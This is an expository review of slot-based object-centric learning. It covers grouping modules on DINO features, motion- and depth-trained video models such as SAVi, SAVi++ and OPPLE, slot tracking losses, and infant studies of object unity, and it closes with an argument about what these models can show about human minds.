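The experiment compared six grouping modules in the same system. A fixed DINO network produced features for 196 patches of each photograph, the module grouped the patches into six slots, and an MLP decoder learned to reconstruct the DINO features. Each version ran three times with the same training procedure, and the table shows the average scores as percentages. The scores in the first three columns are based on the module's own grouping of the patches, and those in the fourth are based on the decoder's masks.

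| Grouping module | FG-ARI | Object mBO | Class mBO | Object mBO, decoder masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 18.6 | 38.3 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| Slot Attention without learned parts | 15.5 | 37.4 | 40.9 | 32.2 |
| Same, with a plain weighted sum | 49.9 | 19.2 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| k-means | 25.9 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 27.5 |
| Soft k-means | 22.2 | 33.5 | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| Soft k-means on a sphere | 20.4 | 19.1 | 22.8 | 15.6 |

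Removing all the learned parts lowers object mBO by only 0.9 points and leaves class mBO almost unchanged. The DINO network and this grouping rule stay fixed during training, so the decoder can't have influenced how the rule divides the patches. The rule's score of 37.4 therefore comes from the DINO features and the rule itself.

This makes the stripes in the DINOSAUR experiment more surprising. A learned Slot Attention module with DINO features as input failed to find objects there when it was trained to help reconstruct pixels, even though a rule that learns nothing finds them in similar features. The datasets differ, but together the results suggest that training on pixels may have led the module to ignore information that simple clustering would have used.

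The rule for grouping features still matters, even if it doesn't have to be learned. The six modules receive identical features, but their object mBO ranges from 19.1 to 38.3. Soft k-means on a sphere divides patches among slots in almost the same way as the version without learned parts, but it rescales each slot to a fixed length after every round and scores about half as high.

Full Slot Attention leads by 3.1 points on the decoder's masks, compared with 0.9 on the patch assignments, and it rebuilds the features slightly more accurately (an error of 0.382 against 0.390). Joy and colleagues conclude that Slot Attention's learned parts mainly improve what the slots contain, while simple dynamics are enough for the grouping.

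The version with a plain weighted sum had the highest FG-ARI of the versions compared, but its score of 49.9 matches that of a trivial baseline that gives every pixel the same label. This version had collapsed to a few active slots. In one photograph, only the slots for a cat and the background stayed active.

The comparison with k-means is less certain than the comparison with Slot Attention. Joy and colleagues started each k-means centre from random noise, whereas the k-means baseline for DINOSAUR spread its starting centres over the data and kept the best of ten attempts. Better starting centres might have narrowed the seven-point gap. Joy and colleagues also tested only one dataset and one source of features, and their decoder scores come from a trained decoder. The result may not carry over to crowded COCO scenes, which have more objects to separate.

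### Training the slots without a decoder

Slots can also be trained on pretrained features without reconstruction. *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (Wang, Shou and Zhang, 2023) removes the decoder and trains Slot Attention with random walks between slots and patches. These walks are calculations in which a step between a slot and a patch is more likely the more similar the two are.

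One kind of walk goes from a slot to the patches and back to the slots. Training raises the probability that it ends where it started. Suppose a walk from slot 1 reaches the mug patches with probability 0.9 and the book patches with probability 0.1. If a mug patch leads back to slot 1 with probability 0.9 and a book patch with probability 0.1, the chance of returning is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

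If two slots covered both objects equally, the chance would be only 0.5. This training goal therefore makes the slots specialise, much as competition does.

It doesn't make the slots cover the whole image. In a picture of a triangle, a circle and a square, two slots could represent the triangle and the circle and leave out everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore added walks that start at a patch, pass through the slots and end at a patch. Training pushes these walks towards patches whose DINO features resemble those of the starting patch, excluding any below a similarity threshold. In effect, this directly trains the slots to group patches with similar DINO features.

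The full method had an FG-ARI of 29.6 on VOC and 39.7 on COCO, two to four points above Wang and colleagues' own implementation of DINOSAUR. On COCO, the score fell to 36.4 with only slot-to-slot walks, to 34.8 with only patch-to-patch walks, and to 29.8 without the similarity threshold. Adding a decoder and a pixel reconstruction loss raised the VOC score by just 0.3 points.

FG-ARI is a weak basis for ranking methods on VOC, but these ablations show that slots can become selective without reconstruction. Wang and colleagues got similar scores with MoCo-v3 and MSN features and somewhat lower ones with MAE. When there were more slots than kinds of things in an image, the extra slots tended to pick out edges. Like reconstruction, the walks don't supply the number of objects in an image.

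### Transfer to new datasets

A slot model trained on one dataset might learn a general way of dividing scenes, or only the regularities of that dataset. To find out which, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, tested models on eight datasets with 25,323 images in total. The datasets included ClevrTex, the MOVi scenes, YCB, ScanNet, VOC, COCO and EntitySeg.

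DINOSAUR, SPOT and SlotDiffusion (which has a diffusion decoder) all transferred reasonably well to other datasets after training on COCO. They were trained with seven slots, but Didolkar and colleagues changed the number to suit each test dataset. The models therefore needed no examples from the new dataset, but the number of slots still reflected how many objects its images usually contained.

Didolkar and colleagues then trained DINOSAUR on different datasets. Models trained on natural photographs worked well on synthetic scenes, but those trained on synthetic scenes did poorly on natural photographs. Training on VOC worked nearly as well as training on COCO, although VOC's photographs contain fewer objects and less variety. The pretrained network stayed the same throughout, so the slot model's own training images matter even when the pretrained features are good.

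The slot model doesn't need many of those images, however. Didolkar and colleagues had up to 240,000 COCO photographs available for training, but the model's score on COCO stopped improving at about 8,000 and its scores on other datasets at about 16,000. This suggests that the slot model mostly learns to use distinctions the features already contain, which takes far fewer images than learning those distinctions from scratch.

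Fixed features may also limit the model, because pretraining didn't prepare them for dividing scenes. Didolkar and colleagues therefore trained the encoder along with the slots. Earlier attempts had failed because the encoder also supplied the target, so training could make the features easier to predict. They used a fixed copy of the original encoder as the target and trained a second copy. The resulting model, FT-DINOSAUR, often matched or beat models trained on the test dataset itself. With the improved training settings and pretrained features as the target, even an encoder with random starting weights reached an FG-ARI of 42.3 and an mBO of 27.3.

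Tian and colleagues make a smaller adjustment, leaving the pretrained network unchanged and adding a layer that adapts its features. They also train a separate module to distinguish foreground from background without labels, so that changes of colour or texture in the background use up fewer slots. The module adds another preference that reconstruction didn't supply, but separating foreground from background doesn't determine where one foreground object ends and the next begins.

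### Recent scores on photographs

DINO computes its patch descriptions in twelve layers, and most slot models use only the last. Bock and colleagues improved the groups by using the last four. Their method, MUFASA, runs a separate Slot Attention module on each of these layers, matches slots that cover similar areas and combines the matched slots with a small learned network.

The table shows object mBO and class mBO in per cent. Slot Attention's scores come from a version trained on pixels. Bock and colleagues scored each model they tested on both the grouping module's masks and the decoder's masks, and reported the better result.

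| Model | VOC, object | VOC, class | COCO, object | COCO, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 51.2 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| SPOT | 48.1 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 51.3 | 59.8 | 34.8 | 45.5 |

With smaller patches, SPOT with MUFASA reached 51.8 for individual objects on VOC. QASA scored lower on VOC (49.7) but higher on COCO (36.7). These scores are about twice those of Slot Attention trained on pixels, but an object mBO of 36.7 means that the best-fitting mask overlaps an object by little more than a third on average. Low resolution partly explains this, because a model that works on 14 by 14 patches can't outline small objects accurately.

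On VOC, MUFASA improves the masks for categories more than those for individual objects, and on COCO it hardly improves the masks for individual objects. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that the model often puts several people into one slot, as earlier slot models do. MUFASA's gains therefore don't come mainly from better separation of similar objects.

The layers divide scenes differently. In a photograph of a person with a dog, Slot Attention put both in one slot when it used the tenth layer. With later layers, it separated them but included parts of the background. Averaging the slots from the four layers did not improve SPOT's object mBO, which rose only when a learned network combined them. Learning therefore remains useful beyond the basic grouping that Joy and colleagues tested.

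### Comparison with models trained on masks

A segmentation model learns directly from example masks. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot models with two segmentation models that find objects without naming them. High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) was trained on 151,000 images and Segment Anything (SAM) on 11 million. Neither was trained on the MOVi scenes used in the test.

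| Model | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | mBO, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, MOVi-E | mBO, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The models trained on masks score highest on every measure, and by the widest margin on mBO, which depends on accurate outlines. Results from HQES show that this performance doesn't require millions of images. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that segmentation models can largely replace slot models for dividing a scene into objects.

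Some of SAM's advantage comes from being able to return as many masks as an image needs. Didolkar and colleagues also tested a smaller version of SAM restricted to a fixed number of masks, like a slot model. Its FG-ARI was then lower than that of the slot models on many of their datasets, though not on ClevrTex or VOC. The smaller network may account for part of the drop, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the number of masks.

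The comparison shows which method gives better masks, but it has little bearing on whether structure imposes objecthood. The segmentation model is trained on example masks that show where people draw object boundaries, so its success doesn't reveal whether a network could find those boundaries without being shown. DINOSAUR is trained without example masks, so it is more informative about that question even though the masks it produces are worse.

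Research on slots also had aims beyond accurate masks. Rubinstein and colleagues stress that researchers wanted separate object representations to help networks handle unfamiliar situations, learn from fewer examples, and reason about cause and effect. Researchers also hoped these representations would shed light on human perception. Rubinstein and colleagues find little evidence so far that slots improve learning efficiency or help to identify causes, and they urge researchers to test these benefits directly.

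Rubinstein and colleagues tried one such test with OCCAM, a method that needs no further training. It cuts out each object with a mask, describes each cut-out separately and classifies the one most likely to show the main object. This should stop a misleading background from affecting the answer. On a set of images with unusual backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5% with HQES masks and 71.5% with FT-DINOSAUR masks. Separating objects can therefore be useful beyond segmentation, but the separation doesn't have to come from slots. Choosing the right cut-out remains difficult. One of the selection rules they tested uses the correct label, so it helps measure the quality of the masks but can't be used in practice.

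## Motion and depth as sources of object boundaries

Video could supply evidence that the still photographs seemed to lack, because the parts of a rigid object move together whatever their colours.

### What motion adds to a still image

In a simple example, a ball that is half red and half blue slides across a still blue carpet. In a row of six patches, the first two show carpet, the third shows the red half of the ball, the fourth shows the blue half, and the last two show carpet. The ball moves one patch to the right per frame. As in the mug-and-book example, each of two slots must give the same value to every patch it covers. The table shows the lowest average squared error when the target is colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and when it is motion (1 for moving, 0 for still).

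| Target | Ball in one slot, carpet in the other | Red in one slot, blue in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.08 | 0 |
| Motion | 0 | 0.13 |

If a ball is half blue and lies on a blue carpet, a model trained to reconstruct colour does best by grouping the blue half with the carpet. Training the model to predict motion instead favours keeping the ball whole, because its two halves move together.

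The example assumes the motion is measurable. If the blue half and the carpet were exactly the same plain blue, a camera would record no difference between them. A rendering program can still compute how every surface moves, so motion data from a simulator may contain information that the video lacks.

Motion can also be a misleading cue to object boundaries. A parked car doesn't move relative to the road, a cup moves with the hand that holds it, and the parts of a rolling ball move in different directions. When the camera turns, the whole picture shifts.

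### Infants and the partly hidden rod

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether four-month-olds use motion to decide which visible parts belong to the same object. Infants watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. The researchers repeated the display until each infant's looking time had fallen by half, then removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and a rod with a gap in the middle. Infants usually look longer at what is new to them, so if they had seen the partly hidden rod as one piece, they should look longer at the rod with the gap.

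The table shows how many seconds longer infants looked at each test object when it first appeared than at the last display with the block. Each row gives data from 16 infants.

| Display with the block | Test object in one piece | Test object with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves, block stays still | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Neither moves | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moves, rod stays still | 0.2 | 0.4 |
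| Black rod above and irregular red shape below move together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

When the rod moved behind a still block, infants treated the broken rod as new and the complete one as familiar. A comparison group that had seen only the top of the rod move looked equally at both. Infants showed no preference when the rod was still, although its ends matched in colour and lined up. They also showed none with a still triangle, which has a simpler and more regular shape. But they treated a black rod and a red shape as connected when the two moved together. Adults judged the still rod and the still triangle to be connected, so they used colour and shape as well as motion.

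When the rod and block moved together, infants again showed no preference. Kellman and Spelke suggest that common motion may have joined them into a single object. Grouping by motion can apparently merge separate objects as well as fail to join parts of the same object.

They conclude that infants may have an unlearned conception of objects as things that hold together and move independently. The results fit that view, but these infants had already spent about four months watching things move, so the experiments show which information they used but not how they came to use it. The effect was also brief, with a clear preference for the broken rod in the first pair of test trials and none in the second.

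Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, extended the result to movement towards and away from the infant, and concluded that every rigid movement without rotation is informative. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the object itself has to move and that a shift of its image alone isn't enough. Infants therefore seem to distinguish an object's movement from their own, a problem that also arises for networks when the camera moves.

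Streri and colleagues (1993), in *Modality specific and amodal aspects of object perception*, report that infants of three to five months perceive two adjacent, fully visible objects as one unit if they move rigidly together. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993), in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, report that infants do not seem to use similar colour and good form to find the boundary between adjacent objects. *The development of contour processing*, a review, cites evidence that motion is not the only influence, since infants more readily perceive a partly hidden object as one piece when the block in front of it is narrow.

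### SAVi: predicting motion from slots

Slot Attention for Video (SAVi), which Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, gives a slot model motion as its training target. The target is optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction the content of each pixel moves between frames. For each frame, the model takes these steps:

1. An encoder turns the frame into a grid of features.
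2. A "corrector", usually one round of Slot Attention, updates the slots from those features.
3. A broadcast decoder turns each slot into a mask and a picture of the predicted flow. Training reduces the squared difference between the blended prediction and the target.
4. A "predictor", a small Transformer, lets the slots exchange information and adjusts them. The results become the starting slots for the next frame.

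The network takes ordinary video frames as input and needs optical flow only for training, so once trained it can also group the pixels of a still image into objects. When Kipf and colleagues showed a trained model the same frame twice, with a box around each object as a hint, it reached an FG-ARI of 88.7.

SAVi was tested on two simulated datasets. MOVi shows plain solids like those in CLEVR, and MOVi++ shows scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds. On MOVi, a version that reconstructed colours did as well as one that predicted optical flow. On MOVi++, predicting flow was crucial, and the version trained on colours did not learn meaningful groups, even with bounding boxes as hints. Video was therefore not enough on MOVi++ without a training target that rewarded the network for using motion.

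Flow from a simulator could include movement that is invisible in the video. To check whether this mattered, Kipf and colleagues replaced the simulator's flow with flow that another network had estimated from the frames without labels, and the benefit was almost the same. The flow also did not mark out the objects by itself, since applying k-means to flow and position gave an FG-ARI of only 32.6 on MOVi++, even with each cluster starting at an object's centre.

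Motion was unusually informative in these datasets because every object moved and the camera stayed still. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that optical flow therefore indirectly labels foreground and background, though not individual objects. When they added camera movement to MOVi++, FG-ARI was about 65.5, even when the model was given bounding boxes as hints.

### How much the first-frame hints tell the model

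Most of SAVi's results depend on hints about the objects in the first frame. Each hint sets the starting value of one slot, and any spare slots receive a fixed value that means "no object". The scores in the table are percentages over whole videos.

| Hint for each object | FG-ARI, MOVi | FG-ARI, MOVi++ | mIoU, MOVi++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 93.7 | 70.4 | 43.0 |
| Box | 93.7 | 77.4 | 45.9 |
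| Centre point | 93.8 | 78.3 | 43.5 |
| None | 78.2 | 47.6 | not reported |

The version without hints trained under somewhat different settings, so the last row doesn't measure the value of hints exactly, but they clearly help. A single point per object works about as well as an exact outline, and scores began to fall only when the points were off by more than about 20% of the average object's size. The benefit therefore probably comes from specifying how many objects to represent and roughly where each one is, and from giving the slots different starting points, rather than from providing the objects' shapes.

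The boxes also set the level of detail. The trained model finds the outline of whatever a box marks and follows it. MOVi++ includes a pair of green toy fists that the dataset counts as one object. The model followed them with one slot when given a single box around both, and with a slot for each fist when given two boxes. It did the same with a laptop's screen and base, although the dataset never treats a screen as a separate object.

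Kipf and colleagues also removed the competition between slots from the corrector, while keeping the boxes. The decoder's masks still competed for pixels. On the first six frames of MOVi++, FG-ARI fell only from 82.0 to 78.3, but mIoU fell from 54.3 to 11.4. They attribute the fall in mIoU to a lost connection between the boxes and the objects. So when boxes give the slots different starting points and the model is trained to predict motion, competition in the corrector adds little to separating the objects, but it matters much more for getting each slot to represent the object that its box marks.

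### Adding depth for objects that don't move

Training a model to predict flow does little to make it separate a stationary object from the background. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains the decoder to predict depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, either alone or together with flow.

The target is log(1 + d), where d is the distance. If a parked car is 8 metres away and the wall behind it is 20 metres away, their targets are 2.20 and 3.04, a difference of about 0.85. If the car were 80 metres away and the wall 92, the gap would still be 12 metres, but the targets would differ by only 0.14. The logarithm makes nearby objects count for more, and Elsayed and colleagues found this kind of scaling crucial for reliable training in early experiments.

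Like flow, depth makes some boundaries easier to find than others. It can separate the parked car from the wall without any movement. It is less useful where the tyres touch the road, because the distance from the camera hardly changes there, and it can't separate a poster from the wall behind it.

SAVi++ also has a larger encoder than SAVi and trains on randomly cropped videos, so its improvement doesn't come from depth alone. Elsayed and colleagues report that SAVi++ handles simulated scenes with moving cameras and 10 to 20 resting objects. In those tests, both models received a box around each object in the first frame.

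Elsayed and colleagues then trained SAVi++ on real driving videos from the Waymo Open dataset. The depth came from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. It covers only scattered points in each frame, so the loss ignored all other pixels. The masks came to follow objects through the videos, although outlines were not a training target. According to Elsayed and colleagues, no earlier slot model trained as a single system had succeeded on complex real videos without direct training on outlines or tracks. The success depended on LiDAR's depth measurements, which ordinary photographs lack.

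### OPPLE: learning objects by predicting the next view

SAVi and SAVi++ receive flow or depth from an external source. In *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction* (2024), Day, Arora and colleagues trained a network called OPPLE to infer both itself. OPPLE takes two consecutive images and predicts the third. During training it also receives the camera's movement, which Day and colleagues compare to the information a brain has about the movements it commands.

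For each image, OPPLE estimates a depth map and, for each object, a mask, a position in space, an orientation and a code that describes the object. It matches objects between the two images by their codes and calculates their speeds. It then moves every pixel along with the object whose mask contains it. Leaving out rotation, a point at position m on object k should move, relative to the camera, to

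m′ = m + vₖ − v_c,

where vₖ is the object's velocity and v_c is the camera's. A separate network, the "imagination network", fills in areas that were hidden before. Training compares the predicted image with the real one.

This helps the network learn to find objects. If it assigned the blue half of the ball to the carpet, it would predict that only the red half moves, and the next image would show that the prediction was wrong. After training, OPPLE needs only one image to produce its masks.

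Day and colleagues tested it in simulated rooms with three textured objects moving at constant speeds. The table shows FG-ARI and mIoU.

| Model | FG-ARI | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| OPPLE | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| MONet, enlarged | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Slot Attention | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Slot Attention, enlarged | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| OPPLE without moving pixels along with objects | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| OPPLE without additional consistency losses | 0.50 | 0.40 |
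| OPPLE with learned rules of motion | 0.58 | 0.44 |

OPPLE separates the objects better than MONet and Slot Attention, but the models differ in both architecture and data. The other two learned from single images and received no information about camera movement. The test scenes also suit OPPLE, which assumes that objects are rigid and keep moving as they were. On another set of simulated rooms with mostly plain colours, its FG-ARI was only 0.37.

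The ablations are more informative because they keep the training images the same. Without the step that moves pixels along with objects, the model still predicted the next view using its imagination network alone, but its FG-ARI fell below those of MONet and Slot Attention. To produce good object masks, the model therefore needed a structure in which the masks determined how pixels move, as well as the task of predicting the next view.

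The exact laws of motion mattered less for the masks, which were almost as good when small learned networks replaced the built-in equations for rigid movement and the effects of camera movement. However, the correlation between estimated and true depth fell from 0.92 to 0.33. This version still gave each object a single position and velocity, so assigning one motion to each mask may be the part of the design that matters most for grouping.

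Even that assumption doesn't guarantee success. AMD, an earlier model that also learns from moving images, assigns each mask a single 2D motion, and its FG-ARI here was 0.19. Day and colleagues suspect that the model focused on the edges of the picture because they moved more than the objects did when the camera turned.

### Keeping one slot on one object

A video model can outline every object correctly in every frame and still fail to track any of them. If slot 1 represents a cup in one frame and a plate in the next, the model has treated the cup and the plate as the same object. Scores computed over whole videos usually penalise such switches.

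In the 2020 benchmark by Weis and colleagues, objects in videos of coloured shapes switched slots in about 20% of cases when MONet processed each frame separately. ViMON reduced this to 0.7% by giving each slot a memory and starting its search from the mask it had predicted for that slot in the previous frame. The k-means colour baseline, which matched clusters between frames by their overlap, had switches in only 2.6% of cases, so a rule that involves no learning can keep most identities stable on simple videos.

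SAVi also carries each slot forward between frames. On CATER, a set of videos of simple solids, it reached an FG-ARI of 92.8 without hints or flow, compared with 7.3 for Slot Attention applied to each frame separately. Much of this gap must come from continuity between frames, because an object counts as correctly grouped only if the same slot represents it throughout. When Kipf and colleagues removed the learned predictor on MOVi++ and passed the slots on unchanged, FG-ARI rose slightly, from 82.0 to 83.0, but mIoU fell by almost ten points.

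Carrying slots forward encourages persistence but doesn't enforce it, and SAVi can swap two objects when one hides the other. SlotContrast (2025) adds a loss that penalises such swaps. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, describe the method and reuse its loss. It compares each slot with all slots in the next frame and turns the similarities into probabilities. Training then raises the probability that slot k matches slot k:

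loss = −log [exp(sim(sₖ, s′ₖ) / τ) / Σₗ exp(sim(sₖ, s′ₗ) / τ)]

Here s and s′ are the slots in the current and next frames, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. For example, with two slots and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.18 when slot 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to itself in the next frame and 0.1 to slot 2. If the slots swap contents, the loss rises to 1.78. The full method compares slots across several videos at once.

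The loss doesn't specify what a slot should represent. Slots that always covered the left, middle and right thirds of the picture could satisfy it if their vectors stayed distinct. Reconstruction and the features still have to make the slots follow objects.

Tran and colleagues see a conflict between the two training goals. A slot must change as an object turns or moves into shadow so that it can reconstruct the current frame, but it must also stay the same to keep its identity. Their model, DSSA, therefore gives each slot two vectors. The local state reconstructs the current frame, while the identity state carries information from frame to frame and receives the contrast loss. A block on the training signal stops the identity goals from changing the local state directly.

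DSSA also weakens updates to slots that lose the competition for patches. Suppose one slot has 0.95 of the attention on every patch and another, whose object is hidden, has 0.05. The weighted mean in standard Slot Attention removes this difference, so both slots receive the same update, and the second may drift to the wrong object. DSSA multiplies each patch's weight by the square root of the slot's share of attention, which is 0.97 for the first slot and 0.22 for the second.

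The table compares the two models with VideoSAUR, an earlier model that predicts how similar each patch's features are to those in a later frame. All three use features from a pretrained DINOv2 network.

| Model | FG-ARI, MOVi-D | mIoU, MOVi-D | FG-ARI, YouTube-VIS | mIoU, YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 40.0 | 10.8 | 49.2 | 29.7 |
| SlotContrast | 63.9 | 25.1 | 49.4 | 32.8 |
| DSSA | 81.2 | 27.8 | 70.1 | 44.7 |

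SlotContrast scores much higher than VideoSAUR on the simulated MOVi-D scenes, although VideoSAUR's FG-ARI there has a standard deviation of 20 points. On the real YouTube-VIS videos, the two have almost the same FG-ARI. DSSA scores about 21 points higher than SlotContrast on those videos and about 7 points higher than the best earlier model in the comparison.

In an ablation of DSSA on MOVi-C, using two states alone raised FG-ARI from 65.5 to 70.2. Weakening uncertain slots alone lowered FG-ARI to 57.6 but raised ARI over all pixels from 53.3 to 71.2. With both changes, the scores were 67.6 and 68.6. It is less clear whether the two states play different roles. The identity state varies less over time, as intended, but when another network used each state to forecast later frames, the results were almost equal, with ARIs of 66.6 and 66.5.

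Object persistence is therefore mostly built into these models. SAVi's architecture passes each slot to the next frame, and the contrast loss defines slot k at one moment as the correct match for slot k at the next. Training on video teaches the models to keep an object in the same slot when it moves or changes appearance. SAVi, for example, trained on six-frame clips but kept following objects through 24-frame videos. OPPLE does not link slots by number and instead learns codes for matching objects, but the matching step is still built in, as is the assumption that a matched object continues to move as before.

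## What the results can and cannot show about minds

The argument from slot models to minds has two premises about networks and two conclusions:

1. A network with slots, trained on images without labels, comes to represent objects.
2. A network without slots, trained on the same images, does not.
3. Therefore the slot structure explains why the network groups images into objects.
4. Therefore a mind's structure may explain why that mind groups the world into objects.

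Premise 1 holds on CLEVR but not on varied photographs when the network is trained to rebuild pixels, so at best it is true for some images and training targets. Most of the experiments also tested only part of the premise. They measured masks, which show which pixels a slot covers, but the network might not represent those pixels as one thing.

### Reading an object's properties from its slot

A network that represents a mug as an object should keep the mug's colour, shape and position together, and separate from those of the plate beside it. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested whether slots do this on five synthetic datasets, including CLEVR and Multi-dSprites. They trained four slot models ten times on each dataset: MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE, which ties its slots to positions in the image.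 For comparison, they trained two variational autoencoders with a single code five times on each dataset, for a total of 250 models. They fixed the models' weights and trained a small network to predict an object's properties from one slot, using 10,000 images for training and at least 2,000 others for testing.

The predictions were accurate in most cases, and they were better for models with a higher ARI. On these datasets, a slot that covers an object usually describes it too.

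The researchers next altered one object per scene without retraining the slot models. They gave it a new colour, repainted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to scenes from Multi-dSprites, which has no triangles. The masks mostly stayed as good as before, although the Hokusai texture lowered ARI moderately in some cases. Predictions for the unaltered objects hardly changed, so the alteration had little effect on their slots. Predictions for the altered object often became much worse. Retraining the small network on altered scenes helped little, so the slot had apparently not stored the object's properties in a usable form.

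A slot can mark out an unfamiliar object without describing it well. The model might have a general notion of an object that doesn't depend on the kinds in its training images, or it might be grouping by colour, which would outline a single-coloured triangle just as well because the triangle is a uniform patch. The repainted objects are a better test, and it was these that sometimes lowered the scores.

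Changes to the whole scene had mixed effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square or adding more objects to CLEVR scenes did little harm to the masks. Cropping the image and enlarging the middle often harmed them considerably, perhaps because the models had come to rely on the usual size of objects.

### Answering questions from slots

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, tested slots on a harder task than predicting the colour of a cube. They connected slot models to a language model that answers questions about photographs. They first trained a small network to convert slots into a form the language model accepts, then trained this network and the language model together on example questions and answers. The slot models did not change. The combined system then answered questions from several benchmarks without further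 training.

The table shows results, in per cent, with the smaller of the two language models. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and in SugarCrepe the model must choose the true caption from two. mIoU measures how well the masks match the annotated objects in COCO.

| What the language model receives | mIoU, COCO | VQAv2 | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 44.7 | 49.4 |
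| DINOv2 features, without slots | – | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Slots from DINOSAUR with DINOv2 | 27.3 | 63.8 | 76.0 |
| Slots from FT-DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| Slots from StableLSD, which has a diffusion decoder | 24.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |

FT-DINOSAUR produces the best masks of the three slot models but the least accurate answers. Across these three and a fourth model that the researchers built, the rank correlation between mIoU and VQAv2 accuracy was −0.2. With so few models, this shows only that good masks didn't guarantee good answers. Dittadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that ARI predicted usefulness well, and Papa and colleagues found the same with textured objects. Part of the difference may come from FT-DINOSAUR's encoder. Singh and colleagues suggest that retraining it on COCO made its features less general, in which case the poor answers are due more to the features than to the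 slots.

The comparison with DINOv2 is uneven because each slot model supplies 7 vectors per image and DINOv2 supplies 196. The slot models still recover most of the accuracy, so their vectors are an efficient summary. But there is only weak evidence for the particular advantage researchers had hoped to find on unusual scenes and on questions about hypothetical changes. On questions about how many things there would be if some were added or removed, FT-DINOSAUR scored 39.1 and DINOv2 scored 37.0. With the larger language model, DINOv2 did better, scoring 45.7 to FT-DINOSAUR's 42.0.

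Another measure comes closer to testing what a slot represents. If someone asks what colour the mug is, the answer should depend on the slot that covers the mug. A wrong answer scores zero. For a right answer, the measure finds the slots that most influenced the answer and calculates how well their masks overlap the objects the question is about. With the larger language model, the slot models answered 64 to 71% of these questions correctly. Their scores were 33 to 41% when the measure ignored which slots had influenced the answer, and only 12 to 16% when it took that into account.

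The language model therefore often used slots other than those covering the relevant objects. Either those slots also held information about the objects, or the language model used the surroundings as a clue. The estimate of influence is rough, though, and an alternative method gave even lower scores but ranked the models similarly.

A good score on all these tests would not show that a model distinguishes things that can move from fixed parts of a scene. MONet gives the floor of a room a slot in the same format as a cube's, and neither slot records that the cube could leave the room and the floor couldn't. If representing an object includes expecting it to move as a unit, the relevant evidence comes from video models such as OPPLE, whose designers built that expectation in.

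### Objects in networks without slots

Premise 2 is hard to test. The Slot MLP control doesn't test it, because that network still had slots. A network with a single code has no masks to score, and by definition it can't put each object in a separate vector. Researchers can instead test whether its code contains information about the separate objects.

Networks without slots often encode information about individual objects too. Dittadi and colleagues trained a network to predict every object's properties from a variational autoencoder's single code. It generally did worse than with slots, but it predicted colour and size in CLEVR fairly well, far better than a guess that ignored the image. Larger prediction networks often brought little improvement, and the researchers conclude that the code contains the information but in a form that is harder to use. The DINOv2 features that led to the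 best answers on VQAv2 and SugarCrepe also come from a network without slots. On Pascal VOC, a rule with no learned parts grouped DINO's patch features almost as well as trained Slot Attention did.

These results support only a weaker version of premise 2, which is that a network without slots doesn't keep its information about objects in separate, interchangeable records. The conclusion about structure must therefore be weaker too. Slots may explain why the information is stored in such records, while something else, such as the training target, may explain how the network acquired it.

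### Sufficient and necessary structure

A successful slot model shows that its structure, together with its images and training target, is sufficient for grouping objects, but it can't show that the structure is necessary. A different kind of network, or an animal, might form the same groups in a different way.

Defenders can reply that ablations test whether a component is necessary, but an ablation tests this only for one design. When researchers remove the competition between slots from Slot Attention and its scores fall, they show that this design needs competition, but other designs may not. Several parts of Slot Attention looked important until someone built a model that worked without them.

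Another reply is that showing a mechanism is sufficient can be enough. If a theorist claims that no general learning method could acquire some ability from the experience an animal has, a single network that acquires it from that experience refutes the claim. Conclusion 4 is only that a mind's structure *may* explain its grouping, and a working example supports that possibility. But given the objection, we can't conclude that structure is what explains grouping in people.

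### The designers' own belief in objects

Using slot models as evidence about human perception looks circular, because human perception inspired the models. Dittadi and colleagues write that work in this field assumes scenes consist of objects and uses that assumption as an inductive bias. Papa and colleagues say a core motive is that humans interpret scenes as made up of distinct objects.

However, the inspiration for a design doesn't determine what it will do. Slot Attention's designers wanted it to find objects, but in one run it produced stripes. On ClevrTex, slot models mostly returned patches of similar colour. Since a slot model can fail in these ways, researchers learn something when it succeeds.

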